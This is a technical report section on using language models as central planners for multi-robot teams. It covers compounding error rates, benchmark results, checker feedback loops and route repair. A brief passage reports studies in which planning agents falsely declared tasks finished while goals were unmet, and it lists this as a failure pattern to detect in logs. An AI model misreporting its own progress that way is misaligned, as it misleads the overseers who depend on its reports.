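GPT-4 Turbo's 0% in the maze does not show that language models in general cannot do the task. Poor route finding was the most likely cause, and it is also what improved most on floor plans in the reasoning models of early 2025. Whole plans have improved too. Qwen3-32B reached an arrival rate of about 70% with whole plans on the maps used by Li and colleagues, under rules that forbid swaps. But those maps can be as small as five by five cells, and neither result shows how a current model would do with two robots in the 32-by-32 maze.

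Tests suggest that LLMs can still have trouble with routes. In *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs*, Ithivatana and Bennett (2026) compared following a given series of movements with planning a shortest route. GPT-5-mini followed short and moderately long instructions accurately, but its accuracy fell on long ones and much more sharply on planning tasks. On a smaller set of planning tasks, stronger models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still had difficulty pushing pallets to their goals in a set order. The models were more reliable with coloured walls as landmarks than with compass directions.

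Monti et al. (2026) tested long-horizon planning in *SokoBench* and traced reasoning models' failures to problems with counting characters and tracking a simple state over many steps. They suggest that longer reasoning alone may not fix these problems. A model needs both skills to find paths from a text map, because it has to count characters to locate a cell and update every robot's position after each move. A program can do both jobs, and stepwise planning with a fresh state and a menu already spares the model most of this work.

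Some recent systems use the language model only for decisions where it may help. Atasever and colleagues let a smaller trained model move the robots and used GPT-4o for only five time steps, for example after some of the goals had changed. The robots then headed for their new goals instead of first exploring the area around the old ones.

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested seven models by having them resolve conflicts between robots, in place of a fixed rule that favours the lowest-numbered robot. Total failed trials fell from 37 to 9, and the average makespan improved for every model, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps. Two Llama models still did worse than a simple greedy method without a language model.

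This is encouraging evidence that models can settle disputes when other tasks are handled for them, but it is little evidence about collisions. Of the 8,511 conflicts, 98% were over which robot should take a goal, leaving only about 170 of any other kind. The robots also made their decisions separately, without a central planner. A direct test of a central planner would supply each robot's shortest route and have the model decide only who waits, who turns aside and when. Comparing the results with runs of the same scenarios without the routes would show how many failures come from poor route-finding.

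## Longer plans and larger teams

A planner that rarely gets an action wrong can still produce mostly invalid plans, because a plan for a team contains many actions and a single mistake invalidates the whole plan.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose each agent's action is valid with probability *p* and errors are independent. A plan for *n* agents over *T* steps contains *nT* actions, so the whole plan is valid with probability *p*ⁿᵀ. The table shows this probability for *p* = 99% and the number of pairs of agents that a checker has to compare in each step, *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

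| Agents | Pairs | Valid 20-step plans | Valid 50-step plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 82% | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 37% |
| 4 | 6 | 45% | 13% |
| 8 | 28 | 20% | 2% |
| 32 | 496 | 0.2% | Almost none |

Doubling the team has the same effect as doubling the length of the plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show that a model's chance of a perfect run falls to a chosen level *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* actions, where *p* is the chance of getting each action right. With *p* = 99%, the chance falls to one half after 69 actions, which is 69 steps for one agent but fewer than nine for a team of eight. With *p* = 99.9%, it takes 693 actions, or about 87 steps for the team of eight. For 90% of its 20-step plans to be valid, a planner with eight agents could make only one mistake in about 1,500 actions.

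Collisions happen between pairs of agents, so they can increase faster than the number of agents. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of colliding in each step, a 20-step plan would be free of collisions 98% of the time with two agents, 57% with eight and 0.005% with 32. These estimates are too pessimistic for a large floor, because robots more than two moves apart can't collide in the next step. Crowding therefore matters more than the number of robots. With 16 robots placed at random, about 18 of the 120 pairs are close enough to collide on an empty 8-by-8 grid, but only about one pair is on an empty 32-by-32 grid.

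### When errors are not independent

When 99% of single actions are valid, the share of whole plans that are valid depends on how the mistakes are distributed. A 20-step plan for eight agents has 160 actions, of which 1.6 are invalid on average. If all the mistakes fall in the same few plans, perhaps because the model occasionally confuses rows and columns, 99% of plans are valid. If every plan contains one or two mistakes, no plan is valid. If mistakes occur independently, about 20% of plans are valid.

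The formula is also too pessimistic when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the planner makes no mistakes on half its tasks and gets 98% of actions right on the other half. It still gets 99% of actions right on average, but 52% of its plans for eight agents are valid.

The same effect probably explains an odd set of figures in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a study of nine models on tasks of different lengths. From an average step reliability of 61%, Mittal projects a success rate of 42% on tasks with eight steps and 24% on tasks with 100. But if each step independently had a 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). The projection probably averages predicted success across many combinations of model and task, and the most reliable combinations raise the average.

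One mistake can also cause others. A model that writes a whole plan and loses track of a robot in step 3 will probably give it impossible moves in steps 4 and 5. The later mistakes add invalid actions but don't lower the share of fully valid plans, since the plan was already invalid. That share falls below the formula's prediction if the error rate rises in later steps even when every earlier step was valid.

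### How step accuracy changes over a long task

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half the runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have been free of mistakes after 15 turns.

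To find the cause, the researchers put false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models did better with a long record that was correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models with their built-in reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A planner without such reasoning may therefore do better if a program deletes rejected answers from the prompt once the planner has corrected them.

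Reasoning also let models do much more in a single answer. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. A 20-step plan for eight robots has 160 actions, so length alone is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models. Coordinating the robots' moves is harder than addition, however, and this addition test doesn't measure it.

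Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, used puzzles in which a model must find a series of moves that puts a list into a given order. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. The researchers fitted an error rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each move, reaching 5% at the 30th. With a constant 2% error rate, the model would have solved 55% of the 30-move puzzles. However, they inferred these rates from the overall scores, and longer puzzles may also be harder for other reasons.

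Mittal's hardest task required a model to follow a hidden chain, where each link showed only the name of the next. DeepSeek-V3 reached the end of all the four-link chains, 67% of the eight-link chains and 27% of the 16-link chains. The success rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 trials. Over long runs of the study's tasks, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. These averages count mistakes caused by earlier ones, so the drop doesn't show that the models became less reliable in runs without errors.

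Results from larger tests are mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models and concludes that success falls faster as tasks get longer than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% for tasks four times as long, but its actual rate was 22.2%. However, the average for all ten models fell more slowly than the same calculation predicts, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to about 34%.

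Long tasks remain difficult for models from late 2026. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, built 105 tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer and each part depends on the results of the one before. None of the six models they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed half of the tasks.

A central planner that works step by step has an advantage over the models in most of these tests, because a program gives it the correct state before each decision. Without that state, shortening the history can make a model less reliable. Success fell more steeply with task length when Mittal gave models a shortened history, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history helped models that didn't reason first. *LEAD* (2026) may help reconcile these results. In its tests, splitting a long task into isolated steps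 improved reliability more than just cutting the context did. For robots on a known map, a list of their current positions and goals is enough to isolate a step.

### One step at a time or the whole plan at once

With a checker, an invalid action requires an extra call instead of invalidating the whole plan. In the team of eight, where each action has a 99% chance of being valid, all eight actions in a step are valid 92.3% of the time. The table compares three ways to get a valid 20-step plan, assuming the checker finds every violation and each new attempt has the same chance of success.

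| Method | Average number of calls | Average number of actions written |
|---|---|---|
| Write the whole plan and start again after any violation | 5.0 | 800 |
| Write the whole plan and rewrite it from the first invalid step | 2.7 | 300 |
| Write one step at a time | 21.7 | 173 |

Stepwise planning produces the fewest output tokens but requires the most input tokens, because each call repeats the rules and the state. With a 2,000-token prompt, it would require about 43,000 input tokens in total, compared with 5,400 for rewriting the plan from the first invalid step.

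In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) found a similar saving with single agents that answered questions by searching databases and documents. Four models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, either chose one search at a time or planned all the searches in advance and replanned only when one failed. The two methods were about equally accurate, but planning in advance used a third to half as many tokens. Robots are a harder case because a robot that has driven down the wrong aisle has to come back, whereas a wrong search changes nothing. A legal but useless move also wouldn't trigger a new plan, because it wouldn't count as a failure.

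*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) compared different intervals between plans for a simulated robot arm. Three models were asked to sort objects in four settings, with 50 trials for each of the 12 combinations. In every combination, replanning after a failed action put all the objects in place more often, by 21.7% on average. Replanning after every two actions gave the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of those results were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that frequent replanning has no clear benefit.

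Taken together, the 12 results favour frequent replanning more strongly than that. If the three intervals tested were equally good and the combinations independent, the probability of the shortest coming first in at least ten of them would be less than 1 in 1,000. But the planner with the shortest interval also had more attempts. In an eight-action task, it could write up to eight plans, compared with two for the planner with the longest interval.

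Including the previous plan in the prompt had a clearer effect, raising the completion rate in 21 of 24 comparisons, by 28.2% on average. Without it, some planners failed almost completely. A planner that can't see its previous plan can easily switch to a different one at each step. This could contribute to the back-and-forth movement of GPT-4 Turbo's robots, but nobody has tested whether including the previous plan would reduce it. Models also tend to keep the mistakes in a plan they are shown.

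Whether a task requires stepwise planning depends on what the planner can predict. Huang and colleagues distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of times an agent has to read a result before it can choose its next action. When they limited the number of turns, 94% of the automatically generated tasks that a model could solve needed no more than three turns. By this measure, moving robots on a fully known map has almost no depth, however many moves it takes, because the planner can predict the result of every move. BoxLift is deeper because the boxes' weights are hidden, so the planner has to see whether a lift succeeds before it can choose which agents to send next.

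Choosing one step at a time can also make a planner short-sighted. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, had Llama 3.1 8B follow links through a network of facts to answer questions. At the first step, the model often took links that looked best but led nowhere useful, and it seldom recovered. When the researchers forced a correct first choice, planning methods that had differed widely did equally well. Simulating the consequences of each option before choosing reduced the problem.

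In the corridor with one bay, a planner that compares the robots' total distance to their goals has to look two steps ahead. When A steps from the middle into the bay and B takes its place, the total stays at three moves, so a planner that looks only one step ahead may not choose this move. The total falls to one on the next step. Wang, Wu and colleagues treat step-by-step reasoning as a purely local choice, which describes a small model from 2024 better than a current model that can work through several future steps before it answers.

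Checking each step also makes it easier to find where a run went wrong. A program can find the first broken rule in any plan, but a decision that breaks no rule and still ruins the plan is harder to identify. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether models could find the decisive mistake in a failed run. On long software tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. Comparing the team's progress before and after each step would narrow the search.

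### Early evidence on team size

The first test of one model with different team sizes used CuisineWorld, a kitchen game that Gong and colleagues built in 2023. GPT-4 directed two, three or four cooks on 12 levels. The game's collaboration score is the share of orders completed on time, averaged over five speeds at which new orders arrive. Across all levels, the score averaged 0.673 with two cooks, 0.694 with three and 0.692 with four.

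Extra cooks helped only when the kitchen was busy. At the fastest speed, completion rose from 31.8% with two cooks to 36.8% with three, then fell to 34.9% with four. At the slowest, it fell from 93.7% with two to 85.9% with four. A perfect planner could leave spare cooks idle, so a larger team should do worse only by chance. Chance may have contributed to the declines, since each result is an average of three runs. Cooks also cannot collide in the game, because each can reach any location at any time and the program carries out their commands one after another.

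Later evidence on larger teams is mixed. In *IndoorR2X* (2026), a language model planner's success rate stayed stable as teams grew from two to five robots, but the total distance they travelled increased. False reports about the surroundings did more harm than missing ones, so updating the planner's information helps only if the updates are correct. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a central planner called COHERENT did worse as the number of robots and the length of the context grew. In one failure, it misjudged how much of the task was done, and the whole team stood idle. The paper was comparing COHERENT with its own decentralized system, and COHERENT's designers might have got better results from it.

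### Four kinds of coordination in CoCoBench

*CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) tested 11 models on 897 household tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. Of these tasks, 415 involve two agents, 288 involve three and 194 involve four. Each task tests one kind of coordination and has its own score from 0 to 1, in addition to a success-or-failure result.

| Kind of coordination | Example | Coordination score |
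|---|---|---|
| Dividing work | Put food in the fridge and turn off the light | min(1, *R*/*M*) |
| Ordering | Fill a cabinet, then close it | *g*(1 − *v*/*n*) |
| Sharing a tool | Slice several foods with one knife | (1 − *c*/*a*) × min(1, *R*/*L*) |
| Handing objects over | Pass objects along by way of a side table | 1 − min(1, (*o* + *w*)/*h*) |

*R* is the makespan of a reference plan, *M* is the makespan of the model's run and *L* is the number of action steps in that run. For ordering, *v* is the number of violations among *n* relevant operations, and *g* is 1 if the run contains no illegal action and 0.5 otherwise. For tools, *c* is the number of clashes in *a* attempts to use the tool. For handovers, *h* is the number that succeeded, *o* is the number of times the transfer point overflowed and *w* is the number of times an agent waited there for nothing.

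The ordering score drops sharply at the first mistake. One violation in ten operations lowers it from 1 to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The tool score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 when one attempt in ten ends in a clash and the run takes 20 steps instead of 16.

The table shows the success rates of models acting as central planners.

| Model | All tasks | Dividing work | Ordering | Sharing a tool | Handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
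| GPT-5.6-sol | 84.8% | 57.3% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 38.1% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.1% | 78.4% | 61.8% | 88.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 89.4% | 47.1% | 75.7% | 40.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 57.6% | 71.6% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.7% | 91.3% | 37.8% | 17.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.6% | 81.7% | 30.7% | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-16B | 29.5% | 79.8% | 37.8% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
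| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 95.0% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 22.1% | 78.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.4% | 53.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two best models did surprisingly badly on tasks that involve dividing work, even though the jobs are independent and weaker models did well. These tasks account for about 70% of both models' failures. On the other three kinds of task combined, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 94% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 91% of the time. The cause is unclear, but the models probably didn't stop too early. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 16.7 steps when it succeeded and 21.2 overall, so its failed runs must have averaged about 38. GPT-5.6-sol's failed runs averaged about 33 steps, compared with 15.8 for its successes.

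The next table gives the same models' coordination scores.

| Model | All tasks | Dividing work | Ordering | Sharing a tool | Handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
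| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-16B | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

A model can score high on coordination yet complete almost no tasks. Cosmos3-Nano-16B completed 1.7% of the tasks with a shared tool but scored 0.86 for coordination. The score measures how the agents behave around the tool, whether or not they finish the task, and it leaves out runs in which no agent tries to use the tool.

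### Successful runs with illegal moves

Chen, Xie and colleagues also recorded how often a run was legal from start to finish, which is close to what "valid plan" means in this report.

| Model | Successful runs | Legal runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.1% | 56.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 13.0% |

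At least a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5's successful runs and nearly half of Qwen3-VL-8B's must have included illegal moves, because both models had more successful runs than legal ones. The true shares are higher if any legal runs failed. By contrast, at least 18% of Claude Opus 4.8's runs were legal but unsuccessful.

Most rule violations in the failed runs concerned the order of actions, such as closing a cabinet too soon. Such violations occurred in 95% of GPT-5.4-mini's failures but only 11% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Agents getting in each other's way contributed to at most 7% of any model's failures. No failure involved an action the agent wasn't allowed to use, because the models chose actions from a numbered menu.

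### One action for one agent at a time

The low number of conflicts partly results from the test's design. The paper defines a joint action with one entry per agent, but the central planner's prompt reads "Choose the single best NEXT action for ONE agent". Two agents therefore can't reach for the knife in the same step or swap places. CoCoBench tests whether a model can track a team's work and order its actions sensibly, but not whether it can coordinate simultaneous actions.

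Planning this way also takes about one call per action. GPT-5.6-sol made 19 calls and took about two minutes per task on average, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 22 calls and took about five minutes.

The same design probably explains why larger teams did only slightly worse. When only one agent acts at a time, adding agents doesn't by itself add actions. The average success rate of the 11 models was 48.8% with two agents, 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four, and the coordination score fell from 0.68 to 0.64 to 0.63. If doubling the team had doubled the number of chances to make a mistake, the success rate would have dropped to about 24% with four agents. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were fairly stable across team sizes, while InternVL3.5-8B's success rate fell from 16.9% with two agents to 7.7% with four.

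On a balanced set of 240 tasks, the researchers compared four models as central planners with the same models controlling each agent separately. Central planning succeeded 48.0% of the time, with a coordination score of 0.69. Separate agents succeeded 39.6% of the time (0.65) if they could send each other messages and 36.7% (0.63) if they couldn't. The researchers attribute the gap to the central planner's view of the whole team. However, some of the gap may come from taking turns, because the central planner saw the result of each action before choosing the next, while the separate agents all chose simultaneously, without seeing one another's choices.

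## What happens when errors are sent back to the planner

A checker can stop an invalid joint action before the robots carry it out, but the team still needs a valid one. Usually the program sends the planner a message describing the error and prompts it again. This works well in some tests and hardly at all in others, depending on what the message contains and whether the planner can use it.

### The feedback loop

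Suppose robot A starts at (0,1) and robot B at (1,2) on the nine-cell floor, and the planner orders A to move right and B to move down. The loop then has four stages.

1. Detect: before either robot moves, the checker works out where both would end up and finds them in the same cell, (1,1).
2. Describe: the program writes a message about the fault.
3. Retry: the program sends the planner the unchanged state, the rejected answer and the message. The checker tests the whole new joint action, because a new move for B could cause a conflict with a third robot.
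4. Stop: if the new answer passes, the robots move. If the planner has used up its attempts, the program falls back on a default action or ends the run.

Some errors appear only after the robots have acted, such as when a group fails to lift a box of unknown weight. The state may have changed by then, so the program has to send the planner a new description of it along with the error.

### How much detail a message needs

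The program could describe the clash between A and B at four levels of detail.

| Level | Message |
|---|---|
| Invalid | "The answer is invalid." |
| Rule broken | "Two robots may not enter the same cell." |
| Agents and place | "A and B both enter (1,1) in this step." |
| Suggested repair | "A and B both enter (1,1) in this step. If A moves there, B can stay, go left or go right." |

The last message takes the most work to produce because the program has to find moves for B that are compatible with every other robot's orders, and a program that could do this for every conflict would itself be a planner.

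*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) varied the error message in 50 short, single-player text games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program rejected the plan if any command was impossible. The model had four calls per game.

| Message after an impossible command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the command | 28% solved | 16% solved |
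| Number and text of the command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus up to 12 commands possible at that point | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all the gain came from the list of possible commands. Whether the model received this information as JSON or prose made little difference. Extra attempts didn't make up for a poor message. With the basic message, Qwen solved four games in a subset of 15, whether it had four calls or eight.

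The list probably helped so much because it revealed facts about the game, such as that a chest was already open. A central planner usually has a menu of each robot's moves from the start, so repeating it would add little. Listing the moves that don't clash with the other robots' orders would be more useful, but Ray and Goyal couldn't test this because their games had only one player.

*Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to joint planning. A model looks at a picture of a railway puzzle, adds pieces of track and submits a complete layout. Several cars then move at once. The run fails if two cars enter the same cell or swap cells, if one leaves the track, or if they arrive in the wrong order. GPT-6.1 Terra, a 2026 model, had five attempts at each of 180 puzzles, and the researchers ran the full test three times. Its first layout worked 22.8% of the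 time.

| What the model received after a failure | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Only the fact that the layout had failed | 36.1% |
| The type of error and the cells involved | 35.4% |
| Three moments of the failed run, as text | 37.8% |
| Three moments of the failed run, as pictures | 39.6% |

Telling the planner what the error was and where it occurred did not help here. The pictures worked clearly better than those short messages, but not clearly better than starting over. With about 40,000 tokens per puzzle for each method, fresh attempts solved 40.6% of the puzzles and attempts with pictures solved 39.1%.

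Older tests had similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a model solved 37 of 50 tasks when a validator reported only that a plan was wrong, and 43 when it reported either the first error or every error. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that repeating the original question without feedback improved results about as much as describing the errors.

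There is at least one recent exception, *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), in which a model wrote lists of rules for acting on random grids. With the same limit on attempts, verifier feedback raised the share of cases with a verified solution by about 14 percentage points over independent restarts. A reusable list has to work in many situations, so an error message may well describe one the model overlooked. In the railway puzzles, the model had the board and the rules from the start and could in principle have worked out the failure itself. Anyone who builds a feedback loop should therefore compare it with fresh attempts using the same amount of compute before crediting any gain to the error messages.

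### Failure patterns and how to find them in a log

| Pattern | Sign in the log |
|---|---|
| The planner repeats a rejected plan | The same parsed answer appears twice for the same state |
| It alternates between two plans | Each answer matches the one before last |
| It fixes one conflict and creates another | The reported conflict changes, but there is always one |
| It makes legal moves without progress | There are no errors, but earlier states return or no subgoal is completed |
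| It declares success falsely | The planner reports that it has finished while the checker still finds unmet goals |

The program should compare answers after parsing, because two answers can differ in wording and contain the same orders.

The next trace is an invented example of the second and third patterns. It uses the corridor with one bay, where A starts at (1,1), B starts at (3,1), and they must swap places. The planner writes whole plans.

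| Attempt | A's moves | B's moves | Checker's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right | left, left | Both enter (2,1) in step 1 |
| 2 | right, right | stay, left, left | They swap (2,1) and (3,1) in step 2 |
| 3 | right, right | left, left | Both enter (2,1) in step 1 |
| 4 | right, right | stay, left, left | They swap (2,1) and (3,1) in step 2 |

Each new plan removes the conflict reported in the latest error message, but none of the plans uses the bay, so the robots still meet head-on in a different place.

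In the railway puzzles, GPT-6.1 Terra often fixed the reported fault but produced a layout that failed somewhere else. After 417 failed first layouts, its next attempt removed the reported fault 175 times when it had pictures of the failure, while fresh attempts removed it 70 times. Of those 175 layouts, 132 failed somewhere else and only 43 solved the puzzle. The model used the feedback, but it usually treated a fault in the whole layout as a local one.

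In the fourth pattern, the checker finds no errors, but a stepwise planner repeatedly sends A into the corridor and brings it back to make way for B.

| Time | A | B | Combined distance to goals | Same state before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | (3,1) | 4 | – |
| 1 | (2,1) | (3,1) | 3 | No |
| 2 | (1,1) | (3,1) | 4 | Yes, at time 0 |
| 3 | (2,1) | (3,1) | 3 | Yes, at time 1 |

This is the back-and-forth movement behind most of GPT-4 Turbo's path-finding failures. Similar stalls happen without robots. *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, a 2026 workshop paper by Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir, describes a central planner directing three agents in a logic puzzle about four houses and their owners, colours, pets and drinks. Each agent had different clues, and in each round the planner chose which agent to ask and what to ask about. When the agents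 were conventional logic programs, the planner kept asking questions that were permitted but rarely produced new information. Only five of 31 rounds produced any before the run was stopped automatically.

When the agents were language models, the same planner solved the puzzle in 48 rounds with one style of prompt and 40 with another. But these agents ruled out possibilities that their clues didn't exclude, four times in the first run and 12 in the second, so some of the progress rested on unjustified conclusions. An exploratory version that added checks on the planner's own steps reached the right solution with the logic programs as agents, so the logic programs themselves didn't prevent a solution. The paper covers only one puzzle and mostly single runs, so we can't tell from it how common such stalls are.

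A repeated-state check misses some cases of the fourth pattern. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes a web agent that had to cut a product's price by 10%. It entered the right price but kept reducing it until step 30 instead of saving it. The price was different each time, so only a comparison with the goal would have exposed the problem.

Agents repeat failed actions often enough that *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests for this directly. The benchmark starts an agent after it has already repeated a failed action three or six times, then checks whether the agent tries something else.

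In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, agents sometimes claimed success falsely. A formal validator checked every action. The 50 tasks came from five domains: stacking blocks, moving balls with a two-armed robot, delivering packages, assigning web traffic to servers and placing hospital patients. The published percentages imply that in 160 runs on solvable tasks, a basic agent declared the goal reached about 52 times and was wrong about 15 of those times. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and their smaller versions.

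### Why retry counts mislead

If a planner has a 30% chance of success on every case and its attempts are independent, it succeeds within five tries in about 83% of cases (1 − 0.7⁵). A planner with a 60% chance on half the cases and no chance on the rest also averages 30% per try, but it succeeds within five tries in only about 50% of cases (0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵)).

| Attempts allowed | 30% chance on every case | 60% on half the cases, 0% on the rest |
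|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 49.5% |

These planners perform about equally well on the first attempt but differ on the first retry. The first planner then solves 30% of the cases it initially failed, while the second solves only 17%. With a limit of five retries, about 75% of the second planner's calls go to cases it can never solve.

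Real planners can be much closer to the second kind. GPT-6.1 Terra solved 22.8% of the railway puzzles at the first attempt. If every puzzle had been equally hard, five fresh attempts would have solved 73%, but they solved 36.5%. The attempts shared no history, so one failure couldn't have led to the next, and the puzzles must have differed widely in difficulty.

Feedback made little difference to this. With pictures, the first revision solved 10% of the failed puzzles. At that rate, four revisions would have solved 35% of them, but they solved about 22%. A report on a feedback loop should give the success rate of each attempt separately, because the total after five attempts doesn't show how little the later ones contribute.

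Planners rarely identify impossible tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made two of the ten tasks in each domain impossible, for instance by removing the only truck in a city. The models correctly labelled these tasks impossible in 32 of 360 runs, and wrongly labelled a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440 runs. The program therefore has to decide when to give up.

### Whether a model can find its own errors

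Papers from 2023 and 2024 cast doubt on whether a model could check its own plans. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), models were no better at verifying plans than at writing them. The 2024 paper on self-verification attributed the gains from feedback largely to giving the model enough guesses and using a reliable outside verifier.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reached a similar result with somewhat newer models. In one arrangement, a second call to the same model reviewed each action before the agent carried it out. Illegal actions ended 66% of runs with this critic and 67% without it. The critic mainly used up time, raising the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 0.6% to 15%. It had access only to the agent's own record, not to the current state.

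The agents could ask for the state at any time, but they rarely did. In 58% of the runs in which they acted at all, they never asked. In principle, the option can only help, because an agent could still read the task, write a complete plan and carry it out without asking. The researchers didn't compare agents with and without this option, so its effect on success is unknown. But models of this generation didn't check the state often enough on their own, and a program that sends it before every decision avoids the problem.

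A planner can explain a failure it has been told about more easily than it can notice one. *Long-Horizon Planning for Multi-Agent Robots in Partially Observable Environments* (Morrison Orozco, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, to direct two robots in simulated homes. Without a separate model call to suggest corrections, the planner repeated failed actions, and the team completed 45% of tasks. With that call, the team completed 66%, and giving the corrector extra information from the simulator raised this only to 67%. The model could identify from the images that a robot was too far from a tomato to pick it up. But the simulator still reported whether each action had succeeded, so the model didn't have to detect failures itself.

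Newer evidence undermines the claim that checking is no easier than planning. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Terra a working railway layout as text, it correctly predicted the state of the board at four later times in 91.3% of cases, but it could build a working layout at the first attempt for only 22.8% of puzzles. When the layout was given as a picture instead, prediction accuracy fell to 70.2%. In a smaller test with text, the model was right in 92% of cases after an irrelevant change to one cell, but in only 79% after a change that altered a car's later path.

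Even a fairly accurate self-check would accept many bad plans. Suppose 22.8% of plans work and the model judges both good and bad plans correctly 90% of the time. It would correctly accept 20.5% of all plans and wrongly accept 7.7%, so 27% of the accepted plans would fail. An ordinary program can check collisions and capacities without such errors, using very little compute. A model's judgement is more useful for goals that are hard to state as exact rules, such as whether a room is tidy.

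### Repairing one route at a time

In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) tested how much of a joint plan a model should rewrite after each round of feedback. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, control of nine robots on a 16-by-16 grid with a few walls. A program scored each plan, and lower was better. A robot that arrived added one point per time step, a robot that didn't arrive added at least 148, and each collision added 100. The starting plan, in which all the robots stood still, scored 1,476, and the best possible score was 144.

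The planner's input always included all nine robots, but the number of routes it could replace in one answer varied. The program accepted a new plan only if it scored better than the current one. A final plan counted as safe if every robot arrived without a collision.

| Routes replaced per answer | Prompt | Safe final plans | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, stopping after 5 failures in a row | First | 1 of 10 | 8 |
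| All nine, stopping after 15 failures in a row | First | 1 of 10 | 26 |
| Up to three | First | 8 of 10 | 24 |
| Up to two | First | 7 of 10 | 25 |
| One | First | 9 of 10 | 40 |
| Exactly three | Revised | 9 of 10 | 20 |
| One | Revised | 20 of 20 | 28 |

Every version kept only improvements, so that rule alone doesn't explain the difference. The amount of work doesn't explain it either, since with the longer limit the nine-route planner wrote about 238 routes per run, compared with 40 for the planner that changed one route at a time.

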